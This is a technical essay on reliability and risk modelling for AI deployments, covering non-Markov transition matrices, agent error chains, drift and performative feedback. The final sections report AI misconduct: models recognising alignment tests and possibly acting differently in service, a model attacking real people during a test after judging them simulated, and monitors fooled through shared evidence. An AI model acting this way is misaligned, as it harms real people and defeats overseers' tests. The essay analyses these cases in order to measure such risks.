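Let X<sub>n</sub> be the state of a randomly chosen deployment after n steps. The list of states is finite, but the next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. Write p<sub>n</sub>(i) for Pr(X<sub>n</sub> = i). Now build a Markov chain that starts with the row p<sub>0</sub> and uses this matrix for step n:

P<sub>n</sub>(i, j) = Pr(X<sub>n</sub> = j | X<sub>n−1</sub> = i).

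(If no deployment can be in state i at that time, any row that adds up to 1 will do.) Let q<sub>n</sub> be the chain's own row of state probabilities. Then q<sub>n</sub> = p<sub>n</sub> for every n, by induction:

- At step 0 the two rows are equal by construction.
- Suppose they are equal at step n − 1. Then q<sub>n</sub>(j) = Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>n−1</sub>(i) P<sub>n</sub>(i, j) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Pr(X<sub>n−1</sub> = i) Pr(X<sub>n</sub> = j | X<sub>n−1</sub> = i) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Pr(X<sub>n−1</sub> = i, X<sub>n</sub> = j) = p<sub>n</sub>(j).

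The last equality adds up every way of arriving in state j. The proof does not require the past to be irrelevant. Each entry P<sub>n</sub>(i, j) is an average over the histories that lead to state i, weighted by how common they are, which is the right average for computing totals.

Because serious harm is absorbing, p<sub>n</sub>(harm) is the probability that harm has happened by step n. The chain therefore reproduces the whole curve of cumulative harm, and so also the hazard at every step and each phase's share of the harm. A single fixed matrix is not guaranteed to reproduce these.

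Medical statisticians reached the same result for patients who move between stages of a disease. Their standard tool, the Aalen–Johansen estimator, applies the counting estimator each time a patient moves and multiplies the resulting matrices. Statisticians had justified it only for Markov processes until Datta and Satten (2001), in *Validity of the Aalen-Johansen estimators of stage occupation probabilities*, showed that its estimates of the share of patients in each state remain valid for non-Markov data. Overgaard (2019), in *State occupation probabilities in non-Markov models*, doubted that one step of their argument held in general and proved the result another way, starting from the same product of matrices.

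Overgaard also points out that with complete records, the estimated shares are simply the observed ones. This is easy to check with counts. If n<sub>i</sub> of N deployments are in state i and n<sub>ij</sub> of those move to j, then

Σ<sub>i</sub> (n<sub>i</sub> / N)(n<sub>ij</sub> / n<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>i</sub> n<sub>ij</sub> / N,

which is the share that the records show in state j. An analyst who estimates a matrix for each month, multiplies them and finds that the curve passes exactly through the recorded totals has therefore learned nothing about whether the Markov property holds. The fit would be perfect for any process.

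### Two deployments in the same state

Suppose that 90% of deployments have a 0.02 probability of a minor incident in any month, and the other 10% have a 0.30 probability. Within each deployment, incidents are independent from month to month. Nobody knows which deployments are the riskier ones, so the analyst uses two states, "clean" and "incident", to record what happened in the latest month. In every month, 4.8% of deployments have an incident.

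For a deployment that was clean in month 2, the chain gives the probability of an incident in month 3 as

(0.9 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.952 = 4.1%.

If that deployment also had an incident in month 1, the true probability is

(0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.70) = 17.2%.

The earlier incident raises the chance that the deployment is one of the riskier ones from 10% to 54%, even after the clean month. The chain still gives both deployments 4.1%, because both are now in the clean state. This figure is a correct average of 17.2% for the few deployments with an earlier incident and 3.5% for the many without one.

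The error grows over longer periods. A deployment with an incident in month 1 has a 19.5% chance of another in month 12, but multiplying the chain's matrices gives 4.8%, the same as for any other deployment. The chain also gives 60% as the share of deployments with no incident all year, but the true share is 71%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because an incident isn't an absorbing state here and the chain has no state for "no incident so far." The chain still gives the correct expected number of incidents over the year, 0.576 per deployment.

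A company can therefore use the chain to plan how many incidents its support staff will handle, but not to decide which customers need a visit. It also can't safely apply the chain to new customers. If half of next year's customers are the riskier kind, 16% of all that year's customers will have an incident in a given month, and the company couldn't predict this from the old matrices. When accidents remove deployments from the count, as in the earlier example of a falling hazard in a mixed population, the later matrices also describe only the deployments that remain.

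The effects of policy changes are the hardest for the chain to predict. Suppose the company closes every deployment that has an incident in its first six months, which is 19% of them. Although the chain matched every past total exactly, it predicts that 4.8% of the remaining deployments would have an incident in month 12, the same as without the policy. The policy would actually halve that rate to 2.4%, because closing those deployments removes most of the riskier tenth, but the chain would lead the company to reject it.

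Even the totals can be wrong when records are incomplete. Gorfine, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes*, state that the estimated shares remain valid for non-Markov data only if the reason a record stops is completely independent of the process. If the company stops tracking, after month 2, the deployments that had an incident in month 1, the estimate for month 3 is 4.2% instead of 4.8%. In a true Markov process, dropping these deployments would waste data but cause no bias, because a deployment's past would not affect its prospects.

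For predictions over several steps, Putter and Spitoni offer the landmark estimator, which requires no assumption about memory. It follows only the deployments that were in a given state on a given date. Of 1,000 deployments, 48 have an incident in month 1, and about nine of those have one in month 12, which gives the correct 19.5%. The other 952 contribute nothing to the estimate. When only some transitions depend on the past, *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* (2020) reduces this loss of data by using the full sample for the others.

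### Do agents' errors breed errors?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence of such dependence for the lower-level chain, in which each step is an action by the agent. It separates the hazard averaged over all histories, which a time-varying chain reproduces, from the hazard for a run with a particular history. In several data sets, the history-specific hazard appears to rise after an error.

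*SWE-agent* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, to repair software. A syntax checker rejected faulty edits, and the agent could try again. 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but after one failed attempt only 57.2% did, and the chance fell further with each additional failure. A chain could represent the first drop with a state for "the last edit failed". The continuing decline is evidence against the Markov property even in that chain, because runs in the same state have different chances of success depending on how many attempts have failed.

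However, a failure may only be a sign that the task is hard. Suppose an agent passes 95% of attempts at half of its tasks and 55% at the other half, with every attempt independent. Its average success rate is 75%, but after one failure, the next attempt at the same task succeeds only 59% of the time, because 90% of failures come from the harder tasks. *RetryRoute* (2026) found a similar pattern in image editing, where one model passed 73.3% of requests overall but only 43.6% of those that another model had just failed. Each attempt was a separate run, so the earlier failure could not have corrupted the later attempt, and the requests must have differed in difficulty.

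The same confusion affects tools that try to predict failure while the agent is still working. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solved one programming task nine times out of ten and another once out of ten. A predictor that uses only the task's identity gets an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but within either task it does no better than chance. In the benchmarks the paper examined, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the score involve different tasks or different models. Among runs of one task by one model, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents.

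*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) also held the model and task fixed, using data from 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee counted a tool call as off the path if half or fewer of the successful runs on that task used the tool. After one such call, the probability that the next was also off the path rose by 22.7 percentage points, more than double the usual rate. Task difficulty can't explain this increase, but one error need not have caused another, since a run's chosen method may require several calls in a row to an unusual tool. A chain with the states "on the path" and "off the path" would represent the dependence on the last call.

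The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite. Researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its own earlier work, and its later accuracy fell even though they had supplied the plan and knowledge it needed. Runs therefore do have some memory, but the raw drop after a failure overstates it.

An operator needs to know which explanation applies, because starting again can help if an error has corrupted the run, but a new run of a hard task faces the same difficulty. Lee estimates that restarting runs three-quarters of the way through, if they are among the third that have strayed furthest, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared policies with a fixed computing budget and found that deciding how much computation to allocate to each task worked better than stopping runs that looked unpromising. Early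 stopping became worthwhile only when a monitor's score within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

### Error, recovery and failure

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of an error with a three-state chain. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, a contaminated one recovers with probability r, and a contaminated one fails with probability b:

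| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's illustration sets q at 0.03 and b at 0.05. Without recovery, 11% of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps, and fewer than half of those are clean. With r at 0.25, 64% of runs have avoided failure, and 58% of all runs are clean. The error rate is unchanged, but a contaminated run now has an 83% chance of recovering before it fails, since 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

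This is a time-homogeneous chain with the same structure as the chain of normal, degraded and harm states. Past errors affect the future only through the contaminated state. The model is therefore adequate if all contaminated runs have the same prospects, but the declining success of repeated edits suggests they may not. If r is 0.25 for the first three steps after an error and 0.05 afterwards, the chance of recovery falls from 83% to 72%.

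Estimating r is difficult. Wang and colleagues used the AI model Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the error. These figures don't show that r is near zero, because the sample contains only failed runs, and an agent that recovered completely would usually have succeeded. Humans also didn't check the annotations, though in the runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the label 59% of the time.

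Some recorded recoveries may also be false. In *RetryRoute*, a second automatic judge confirmed 84–93% of the images that passed on the first attempt, but only 51–75% of those that passed after a failure. A company that relied on the first judge would move too many systems from the degraded state back to normal.

### Adding memory to the state

An analyst can restore the Markov property by putting the relevant part of the past into the state. In the minor-incident example, the number of incidents so far is enough. Each deployment's months are independent, so the order of its incidents adds no information about which kind it is. With 1,000 deployments, the analyst would have the following rows for month 3.

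| Incidents in months 1 and 2 | Deployments | Chance of an incident in month 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 913 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 77 | 17.2% |
| 2 | 9 | 28.9% |

These probabilities are exact for every possible history, but the analyst has to estimate the last one from nine deployments, and by the end of the year there are 13 rows to fill. A simpler state, "has had an incident", combines the last two rows and is no longer exact. A count of incidents also fails if recent incidents matter more than old ones, because the state would then have to record their dates.

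**Time since an event.** In a semi-Markov process, the chance of leaving a state may depend on how long the system has been in it. Mingione, Lagona and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Risk Assessment via Nonhomogeneous Hidden Semi-Markov Models with Penalized Vector Auto-Regression*, use one for episodes of air pollution in the Norwegian city of Bergen. If a system has spent d steps in state k, it leaves with probability q<sub>k</sub>(d) and then moves to state j with probability ω<sub>kj</sub>, so

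Pr(k → j after d steps) = q<sub>k</sub>(d) ω<sub>kj</sub>.

If q<sub>k</sub>(d) is the same for every d, this is an ordinary Markov chain. Otherwise, the pair (state, time in the state) has the Markov property, provided that nothing earlier matters.

Tracking the time since an update often requires no extra states. If every deployment receives the update on June 1, the date determines the time since the update, so a separate matrix for each week can account for it. The model needs the extra clock when deployments update on different dates, or when the risk depends on the age of a fault. In the twelve-month example, only about four deployments in 100 are degraded in a typical month of operation, so dividing them by the age of the fault would leave about one in each row. Mingione and colleagues avoid this problem with a regression in which a transformed q<sub>k</sub>(d) changes linearly with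 d. The regression needs two numbers per state instead of one for each duration, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. A slope of zero gives back the Markov chain, so the analyst can test whether the clock is necessary.

**Hidden states.** The analyst can instead include a hidden state in the model and infer it from the records. In the minor-incident example, the hidden state is whether a deployment is one of the riskier ones. The probability that it is starts at 10%, rises to 62.5% after an incident in month 1 and falls to 54% after a clean month 2. The probability of an incident in month 3 is then 0.54 × 0.30 + 0.46 × 0.02, which gives the correct 17%. The hidden and observed states together form a Markov chain, although the observed states alone do not.

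This model has three unknown numbers, the share of riskier deployments and the two incident rates, but estimating them requires at least three months of records for the same deployments. One month of records gives only the average rate, 4.8%. Two months cannot distinguish the true mix from one in which 24.6% of deployments have a monthly rate of 19.5% and the rest never have an incident. The two mixes differ in month 3, when the chance of an incident after two in a row is 28.9% in the true mix and 19.5% in the other.

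The chain ends when serious harm occurs, so a deployment can't have repeated records of it. The analyst has to rely on minor incidents and assume that deployments prone to them are also prone to serious harm. Gorfine and colleagues describe a similar assumption in medical models, where one unobserved factor raises or lowers a patient's risk of every transition. They warn that a single factor may be too simple, and that the data may not be enough to check the assumptions behind it.

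**The company can fit a separate chain to each type of deployment** if it can see what makes some riskier, such as a missing approval step, and label them in advance. This restores the Markov property if the labels are right, deployments of the same type share the same transition probabilities, and their moves depend only on the current state. But in the minor-incident example, the chain for the riskier type would be fitted to only 100 of the 1,000 deployments.

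When the types have no labels, the data may support very few of them. *Heterogeneous Variational Inference for Markov Degradation Hazard Models* (Yasuno, 2026) analysed 104,703 inspections of 280 industrial pumps between 1991 and 2025. The pumps wore out at very different speeds, but the records supported only two groups, containing 73% and 27% of the pumps. A third group would have contained 2.9%, below Yasuno's minimum of 5%. There was less evidence than one would expect from so many inspections, because only 2.4% of the intervals between them showed a pump getting worse, even with condition divided into eight levels.

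Types may also change. Botha and colleagues describe a credit model in which a firm can switch between a faster and a slower chain as it ages. Its past ratings affect the probability that it is currently following the faster one. An AI deployment could switch similarly when a customer connects new tools. The analyst would then need hidden states as well as separate chains, and enough records to estimate the switching.

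Which of these remedies the company needs depends on the decision it is making. It needs none of them to forecast total harm under unchanged conditions. To choose which deployments to inspect, it needs whatever part of the history separates the risky ones from the rest. The order tests for agents' logs can show that the last state is not enough, but they don't identify what is missing.

### Severity, shared causes and unlisted failures

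Even a chain with the right memory gives the probability of serious harm but not its size. Suppose two agents each have the 11.4% yearly risk of the twelve-month example. Every serious harm from the first agent costs $20,000. For the second, 99 harms in 100 cost $20,000 and one costs $50 million. The expected loss over the year is about $2,300 for the first agent and $59,000 for the second, although their matrices may be identical. Banks handle this by estimating the loss after a default separately from its probability, as Botha and colleagues explain. An AI company could do the same, but it has the fewest records of the rare, very large losses that make up most of the total.

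A chain for one deployment also doesn't show whether several deployments are likely to fail together. Suppose a company runs 200 deployments, each with a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm this week. If they are independent, the expected number of harms is one, and ten or more would be almost impossible. Suppose instead that one week in a hundred, a bad change by the provider gives every deployment a 30% chance of causing harm, while in other weeks the chance is 0.2%. Each deployment's overall chance of harm in a given week is still about 0.5%, and the expected number is still one, but in a bad week about 60 deployments cause harm. The chain for a single deployment is the same in both cases, although an insurer or an emergency team would need very different reserves.

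Shared causes don't necessarily bias the averages. *Nonparametric analysis of nonhomogeneous multistate processes with clustered observations* shows that analysts can estimate average state probabilities from groups of dependent units, even without the Markov property. But calculating the chance of a bad week requires adding a state to the model for the provider that all 200 deployments share. Two years of records would contain about one bad week, no matter how many customers they covered.

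Backups and checks are subject to the same problem. If two checks miss a dangerous action in the events M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, the chance that both miss it is

Pr(M<sub>1</sub>) × Pr(M<sub>2</sub> | M<sub>1</sub>).

Wang and colleagues stress that the value of the second check depends on how often it misses the cases the first one missed, not on its overall accuracy. In *RetryRoute*, if the models' failures had been independent, the backup model would have failed on about 27% of the requests that the other model had failed. It failed on 56%. Using a different model helped, but much less than the backup's overall success rate suggested.

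Wang and colleagues also cite research on AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes had to block 7.4% to be equally safe. For the invoice agent, three approvals based on one forged supplier record provide little more evidence than a single approval.

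Errors can also spread between agents. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which malicious content in shared files reached 60–80% of the agents after up to eight handoffs. A deployment's hazard then depends on its neighbours' states as well as its own. If each of 200 deployments can be normal or degraded, their joint state has 2<sup>200</sup> possible values. If all the deployments are alike and equally exposed to one another, the number that are degraded is a sufficient state, with 201 possible values.

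Finally, the matrix contains only the kinds of failure that someone has listed. While reading failed runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found ones that had crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent in charge. The surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A search of the raw logs found the crash in 26 of the 58 runs in one part of a public benchmark, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. In 21 of those 25, the agent labelled as responsible in the benchmark was not the one in charge. The standard lists of failure types had no category for this kind of crash.

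An unlisted failure like this is hard to see in a transition matrix because the analyst assigns it to an existing state and the row still adds up to 1. Analysts could add an "unexplained" state for failures that no one has identified yet, and have people read a sample of complete logs to find them. This would give a rate for failures that people have noticed but not understood. It would give no probability for a kind of failure that has not yet occurred, such as the theft through edited supplier records that became possible only with an update.

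## Where constant-condition assumptions fail for learning systems

An analyst who fits a transition matrix to last year's records and uses it for next year assumes that some conditions stay the same. Standard reliability theory usually makes four such assumptions: a fixed operational profile, a constant failure rate between interventions, an environment that does not react to the system, and tests that resemble actual use. AI systems can violate all four. Whether using a separate matrix for each date solves the problem depends on what causes the change.

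### Change by the clock and change by the path

Some changes follow the calendar. A new version arrives on June 1, or invoices pile up at the end of each quarter. The chance of moving from state i to state j then depends on the date, but on nothing else in the past:

Pr(X<sub>n+1</sub> = j | X<sub>n</sub> = i, earlier history) = P<sub>n+1</sub>(i, j).

Other changes come from what the system itself has done. For example, an agent may save a false note about a supplier and rely on it for months. Let H<sub>n</sub> stand for everything that has happened up to step n, including the system's outputs, tool calls and saved notes. The matrix then has to depend on it:

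Pr(X<sub>n+1</sub> = j | X<sub>n</sub> = i, H<sub>n</sub> = h) = P<sub>n+1</sub>(i, j; h).

Two deployments in the same state on the same date can now have different chances of causing harm.

Suppose that each week, an agent at one company has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm and a 1% chance of saving a false note to its memory. A false note raises the weekly chance of harm, or hazard, to 2% until someone deletes it. If every deployment starts with no false notes, about 16% of the unharmed ones hold one after 20 weeks, and their average hazard has risen from 0.1% to 0.4%. At a second company, no agent ever saves a false note, but attackers gradually learn how to exploit the agents, and the hazard follows the same curve. The two companies could fit identical weekly transition matrices. If both now wipe their agents' memories, the hazard falls back to 0.1% at the first company and stays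 at 0.4% at the second, but the fitted matrices predict no drop at either.

The first company could fix its model by adding "holds a false note" to the list of states, just as adding a count of past incidents fixed the earlier example. This works for one known kind of note, but an agent's memory may hold thousands of notes in ordinary language, and nobody can list in advance which combinations are dangerous.

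De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, make a similar distinction for programs that learn from data. In one example, a program predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, where a one has a 20% chance at odd steps and an 80% chance at even steps. A learner that ignores the step number does no better than random guessing, but one that treats odd and even steps separately is soon wrong only 20% of the time. In another example, each value has a 10% chance of repeating the previous one. A learner that works this out can predict the next few values fairly well but not distant ones, because zero and one become equally likely. Similarly, an analyst can prepare for a scheduled change years ahead, but a deployment's history is less useful for predictions further into the future.

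### A changing mix of work

With a fixed operational profile, engineers can measure a failure rate in testing and expect the same rate in service. If a share w<sub>k</sub> of the tasks is of type k, and the system fails on such a task with probability f<sub>k</sub>, the overall failure rate is

Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>f<sub>k</sub>.

Suppose the invoice agent fails on 0.1 of every 1,000 domestic invoices and 2 of every 1,000 foreign ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.195 per 1,000 when 5% of invoices are foreign, and rises to 0.48 per 1,000 at the end of a quarter, when 20% are foreign. Using a separate matrix for the end of each quarter fully accounts for this change. To write that matrix, the analyst needs a forecast of the share of foreign invoices but no new failure data.

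General-purpose AI systems cause two further difficulties. Users can give an agent a kind of task that nobody tested, so f<sub>k</sub> is unknown and even a correct forecast of the mix won't give the failure rate. The mix may also depend on the agent's own record, because people give more difficult work to a system that has done well. If staff raise the foreign share of the agent's invoices by two percentage points after every clean month, the share goes from 5% to 25% after ten clean months, and the agent fails nearly three times as often per invoice. A deployment that had an early accident and stayed at 5% would now have the lower failure rate. An analyst who took a clean record as a sign of low risk would rank these two deployments in the wrong order. A matrix that depends only on the date would give both the same rate.

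### Frozen weights, memory and retraining in service

A constant failure rate lets an engineer add up operating time across machines and dates. This assumption seems to suit most commercial models between releases because their weights do not change, but other parts of the system may.

| What changes in service | When it changes | What the chain needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing inside the system | Only at a release | One matrix per release, if the work and environment are steady |
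| Memory and permissions | After any task | The condition of the memory as part of the state |
| Weights, through retraining in service | Often on a schedule | New matrices on known dates, with entries that depend on the data collected |
| Weights, code or learning method, changed by the system itself | Whenever the system keeps a change | A matrix that depends on history, and perhaps new states |

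Pan and colleagues point out that when an agent has a lasting memory, its later behaviour depends on its task lists, permissions and credentials, and on the effects it has already had on the outside world. Attackers can also plant false memories in some agents by sending ordinary queries. Pan and colleagues recommend recording where each stored item came from, what authority it carries and whether the company can recover from an error in it. With these records, an analyst could at least separate deployments with unverified memories from the rest.

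If a company retrains its deployed model every Sunday on the week's conversations, the analyst knows when the transition matrix will change. But the new entries depend on what users and the model said to each other, so the analyst can estimate them only afterwards.

Pan and colleagues describe self-modifying systems that turn experience into lasting changes to their own weights and can also change the process that produces later improvements. They propose treating each self-update that the system keeps as a repair with its own version number. Under this proposal, the company would record the exact configuration before and after the update, have someone test the new version independently, and compare its failures in service with those of the old one. People would have to approve any change with serious consequences.

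This gives the analyst a dated list of versions, and so a time-varying chain for the past. It also guards against two dangers that Pan and colleagues name: an update may damage abilities the system already had, and a higher test score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test. Independent tests matter because a system that judges its updates by its own loss, its measure of error, could keep faulty ones. Bajaj describes an error in one line of a widely used training library that made the program calculate its updates wrongly while the loss kept falling. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with another developer's specification.

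Comparing failures is harder. Suppose the old version has one minor failure a week and an update doubles the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the company needs about 23 weeks of records for each version. An agent that modifies itself every week never runs one version for that long. Adding more agents doesn't help if each modifies itself differently, because each version still runs on only one agent.

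The company could instead collect proposed changes and release them to all its agents once a month. A hundred agents running the same version would together accumulate 23 weeks of operating time in under two days. The agents would learn more slowly, but most changes would again follow a schedule. The analyst still couldn't predict what next month's update will do. Calling it a "repair" may encourage too much optimism, because a repair normally responds to a known failure, whereas a system may modify itself to gain an ability nobody asked for.

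### Drift that comes and goes

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models an AI system that handles some tasks alone and passes others to a team of human reviewers. The model does not assume a constant failure rate, but it restricts changes in the system's reliability to moves between a normal regime and one or more drift regimes. Each task has a risk score, and the same score means a higher expected cost from errors in a drift regime than in the normal one.

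The regime θ follows a Markov chain with fixed transition rates. Wang and Rachev assume that the chain can get from any regime to any other, so every regime keeps coming back and the system spends a definite long-run share π<sub>θ</sub> of its time in each. The best policy passes a task to a person when

c<sub>auto</sub>(s, θ) ≥ c<sub>h</sub> + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ).

Here c<sub>auto</sub> is the expected cost of errors if the system handles a task with score s without human review, c<sub>h</sub> is the cost of a human review, and V is the expected future cost with q tasks in the queue. The last two terms together give the cost of adding one task to the queue. The policy sends fewer tasks to people as the queue grows, and more in a worse regime if the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion.

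Wang and Rachev also derive a limit on what any policy can achieve. Let λ<sub>min</sub>(θ) be the number of tasks a day that must go to people in regime θ to keep the cost of errors within a safety limit, and suppose there are m reviewers who can each handle μ tasks a day. The team can keep up in the long run if

Σ<sub>θ</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>λ<sub>min</sub>(θ) < mμ.

If the left side is larger, then either the queue grows without limit or the company breaks its safety limit.

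Suppose a team can review 150 tasks a day, and safety requires 100 reviews a day in the normal regime and 400 during drift. If normal spells last 90 days on average and drift spells last 10, the system drifts 10% of the time and needs an average of 130 reviews a day, which the team can manage. If drift spells last 30 days, the average is 175 and no policy will work. Even in the manageable case, a ten-day drift spell adds 2,500 tasks to the queue, which the team needs 50 normal days to clear.

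Assuming that regimes recur brings back constant conditions at a higher level, because the failure rate then varies by fixed rules. Under that assumption, the company can use past drift spells to predict how long future ones will last and plan staffing from a single long-run average.

The assumption is reasonable for a temporary disturbance, such as a seasonal change in customers' requests, but doubtful for a permanent change. A retired model version doesn't return, and attackers don't forget a technique that works. If the drift regime in the example never ended, the backlog would grow by 250 tasks a day. A company that has seen conditions change once and not change back has no data on how long such a change lasts. The long-run share of time spent drifting is also only a rough guide for a single product's lifetime. In a two-year deployment, the actual share would have a standard deviation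 of about five percentage points around its average of 10%.

Wang and Rachev's model also leaves out some of the changes already described. Risk scores always come from the same distribution, so the mix of work never changes. The rates of moving between regimes don't depend on how the company runs the system. The policy takes each new regime into account as soon as it begins, whereas staff in a real company would first have to notice the drift.

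### An environment that responds

Engineers usually treat a system's environment as fixed, or as changing independently of the system. The sea, for example, does not get rougher because an underwater vehicle survived its last dive. Engineers can therefore use old records of the environment to predict the risk to a new system.

AI systems often change the data they later receive. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction. New data come from a distribution D(θ), where θ now stands for the deployed model's settings, rather than from a fixed distribution D. Suppose a company uses a model to predict the average size of next month's fraudulent invoices, and staff look most closely at invoices near that size. Fraudsters respond by asking for less, and the average fraud becomes $2,000 plus half the prediction. A prediction of $10,000 leads to frauds averaging $7,000.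 After retraining, the model predicts $7,000, and the average falls to $5,500. With further retraining, the process settles at $4,000, where the prediction equals the average it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles like this if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If the fraudsters moved by more than a dollar for every dollar of change in the prediction, the predictions could swing more and more widely. A settled model isn't necessarily the best one for the company, because another might lead to less fraud.

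In this example, each month's transition matrix depends on the current model, which depends on earlier data, so how the matrix changes depends on the path the system has taken. Matrices fitted to past months describe only the sequence of models that the company deployed. If the retraining settles, a single matrix may be enough again. Records from before the first deployment don't show how strongly fraudsters will respond, so the company can't use them to predict whether the retraining will settle.

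De Silva and colleagues also include feedback in their theory. They give an example in which the learner's prediction sets the probability that the next value repeats the last. But in the run they plot, this probability is 0.1 whatever the learner predicts, so the run doesn't show how well their learner handles feedback.

The environment can also become more dangerous without reacting to a particular system. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were running software meant for authorized security tests, often with cheap open models. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, but attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have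 gone unnoticed for years.

Suppose a forgotten key puts a deployment in a chain's degraded state. Each month, attackers find the key and cause serious harm with probability 1%, and staff remove it with probability 10%. Harm comes before removal in 1/11 of cases, or 9%. If the attackers' probability rises to 50%, harm comes first in 5/6 of cases, or 83%, even though the agent is the same and staff forget no more keys.

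A company hit by this general rise can represent it with a new matrix that starts in September. It couldn't have estimated that matrix from records up to August, and the NCSC's warning contains no rate to use instead. Other probabilities may be changing too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that AI also helps people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever. The project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand weaknesses in a month. If staff in the example removed keys with probability 40% instead of 10%, harm would come first in 56% of cases. A matrix that changes only with the date is not enough if attackers study one company's agent and adapt to its defences, because the risk then depends on what the company has already done.

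### Tests that a model can recognize

If tests represent deployment, a company can measure a system's failure rate before anyone outside the company is at risk. The preceding problems arise because deployment conditions change after the test. A model that recognizes a test can also make the results unrepresentative by behaving differently in deployment, even on the same day, with the same weights and the same kind of task.

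Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of the model. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't mean that it behaved differently in 96% of cases. If f<sub>1</sub> is the rate of bad behaviour when the model suspects a test and f<sub>0</sub> is the rate when it doesn't, then

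test rate = 0.96f<sub>1</sub> + 0.04f<sub>0</sub>
service rate = sf<sub>1</sub> + (1 − s)f<sub>0</sub>,

where s is the share of tasks in service that the model suspects of being tests. If s is also 0.96, the two rates are equal. If s is zero, f<sub>0</sub> is 5% and the model always behaves well when suspicious, the test rate is 0.2% and the service rate is 25 times as high.

The figure also means that a clean test provides much weaker evidence about an unsuspecting model. A thousand clean cases would normally put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%. If the model was unsuspecting in only 40 of them, the upper bound on f<sub>0</sub> is 7.2%, and even that assumes those 40 cases are typical of real work.

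Anthropic's own audits of the model give a lower figure for a stricter measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of whether the effect makes behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. An analyst needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a test result.

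Suspicion does not always improve behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident in which that model attacked real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. For such a model, f<sub>1</sub> could be higher than f<sub>0</sub>, and the test rate would then overstate the danger in ordinary service. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly thinks real people are simulated can hurt them.

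A model can behave differently in tests and in service on the same date, so a separate matrix for each date doesn't capture the difference. The analyst needs one matrix for tests, another for service, and some evidence of how the two are related. More realistic tests help, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates real deployment environments for this purpose. Closely monitored early use can also provide evidence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider use by its staff, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

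### Averages that never settle

Engineers often summarize a repairable system by its mean time between failures, which is the operating time divided by the number of failures, and its long-run availability, which is the share of time in which the system works. Both converge as records accumulate under constant conditions, but they may not if the transition matrices keep changing.

Suppose an agent has two minor failures a month in its first year. An update then halves the rate, and a year later a rise in attacks quadruples it.

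| Year | Failures a month | Mean time between failures, that year | Mean time between failures, since launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 months | 0.50 months |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 months | 0.67 months |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 months | 0.43 months |

After the first year, the figure since launch no longer describes the current system. It overstates the risk at the end of the second year and understates it at the end of the third. More data wouldn't correct it, because there is no fixed value for it to converge to.

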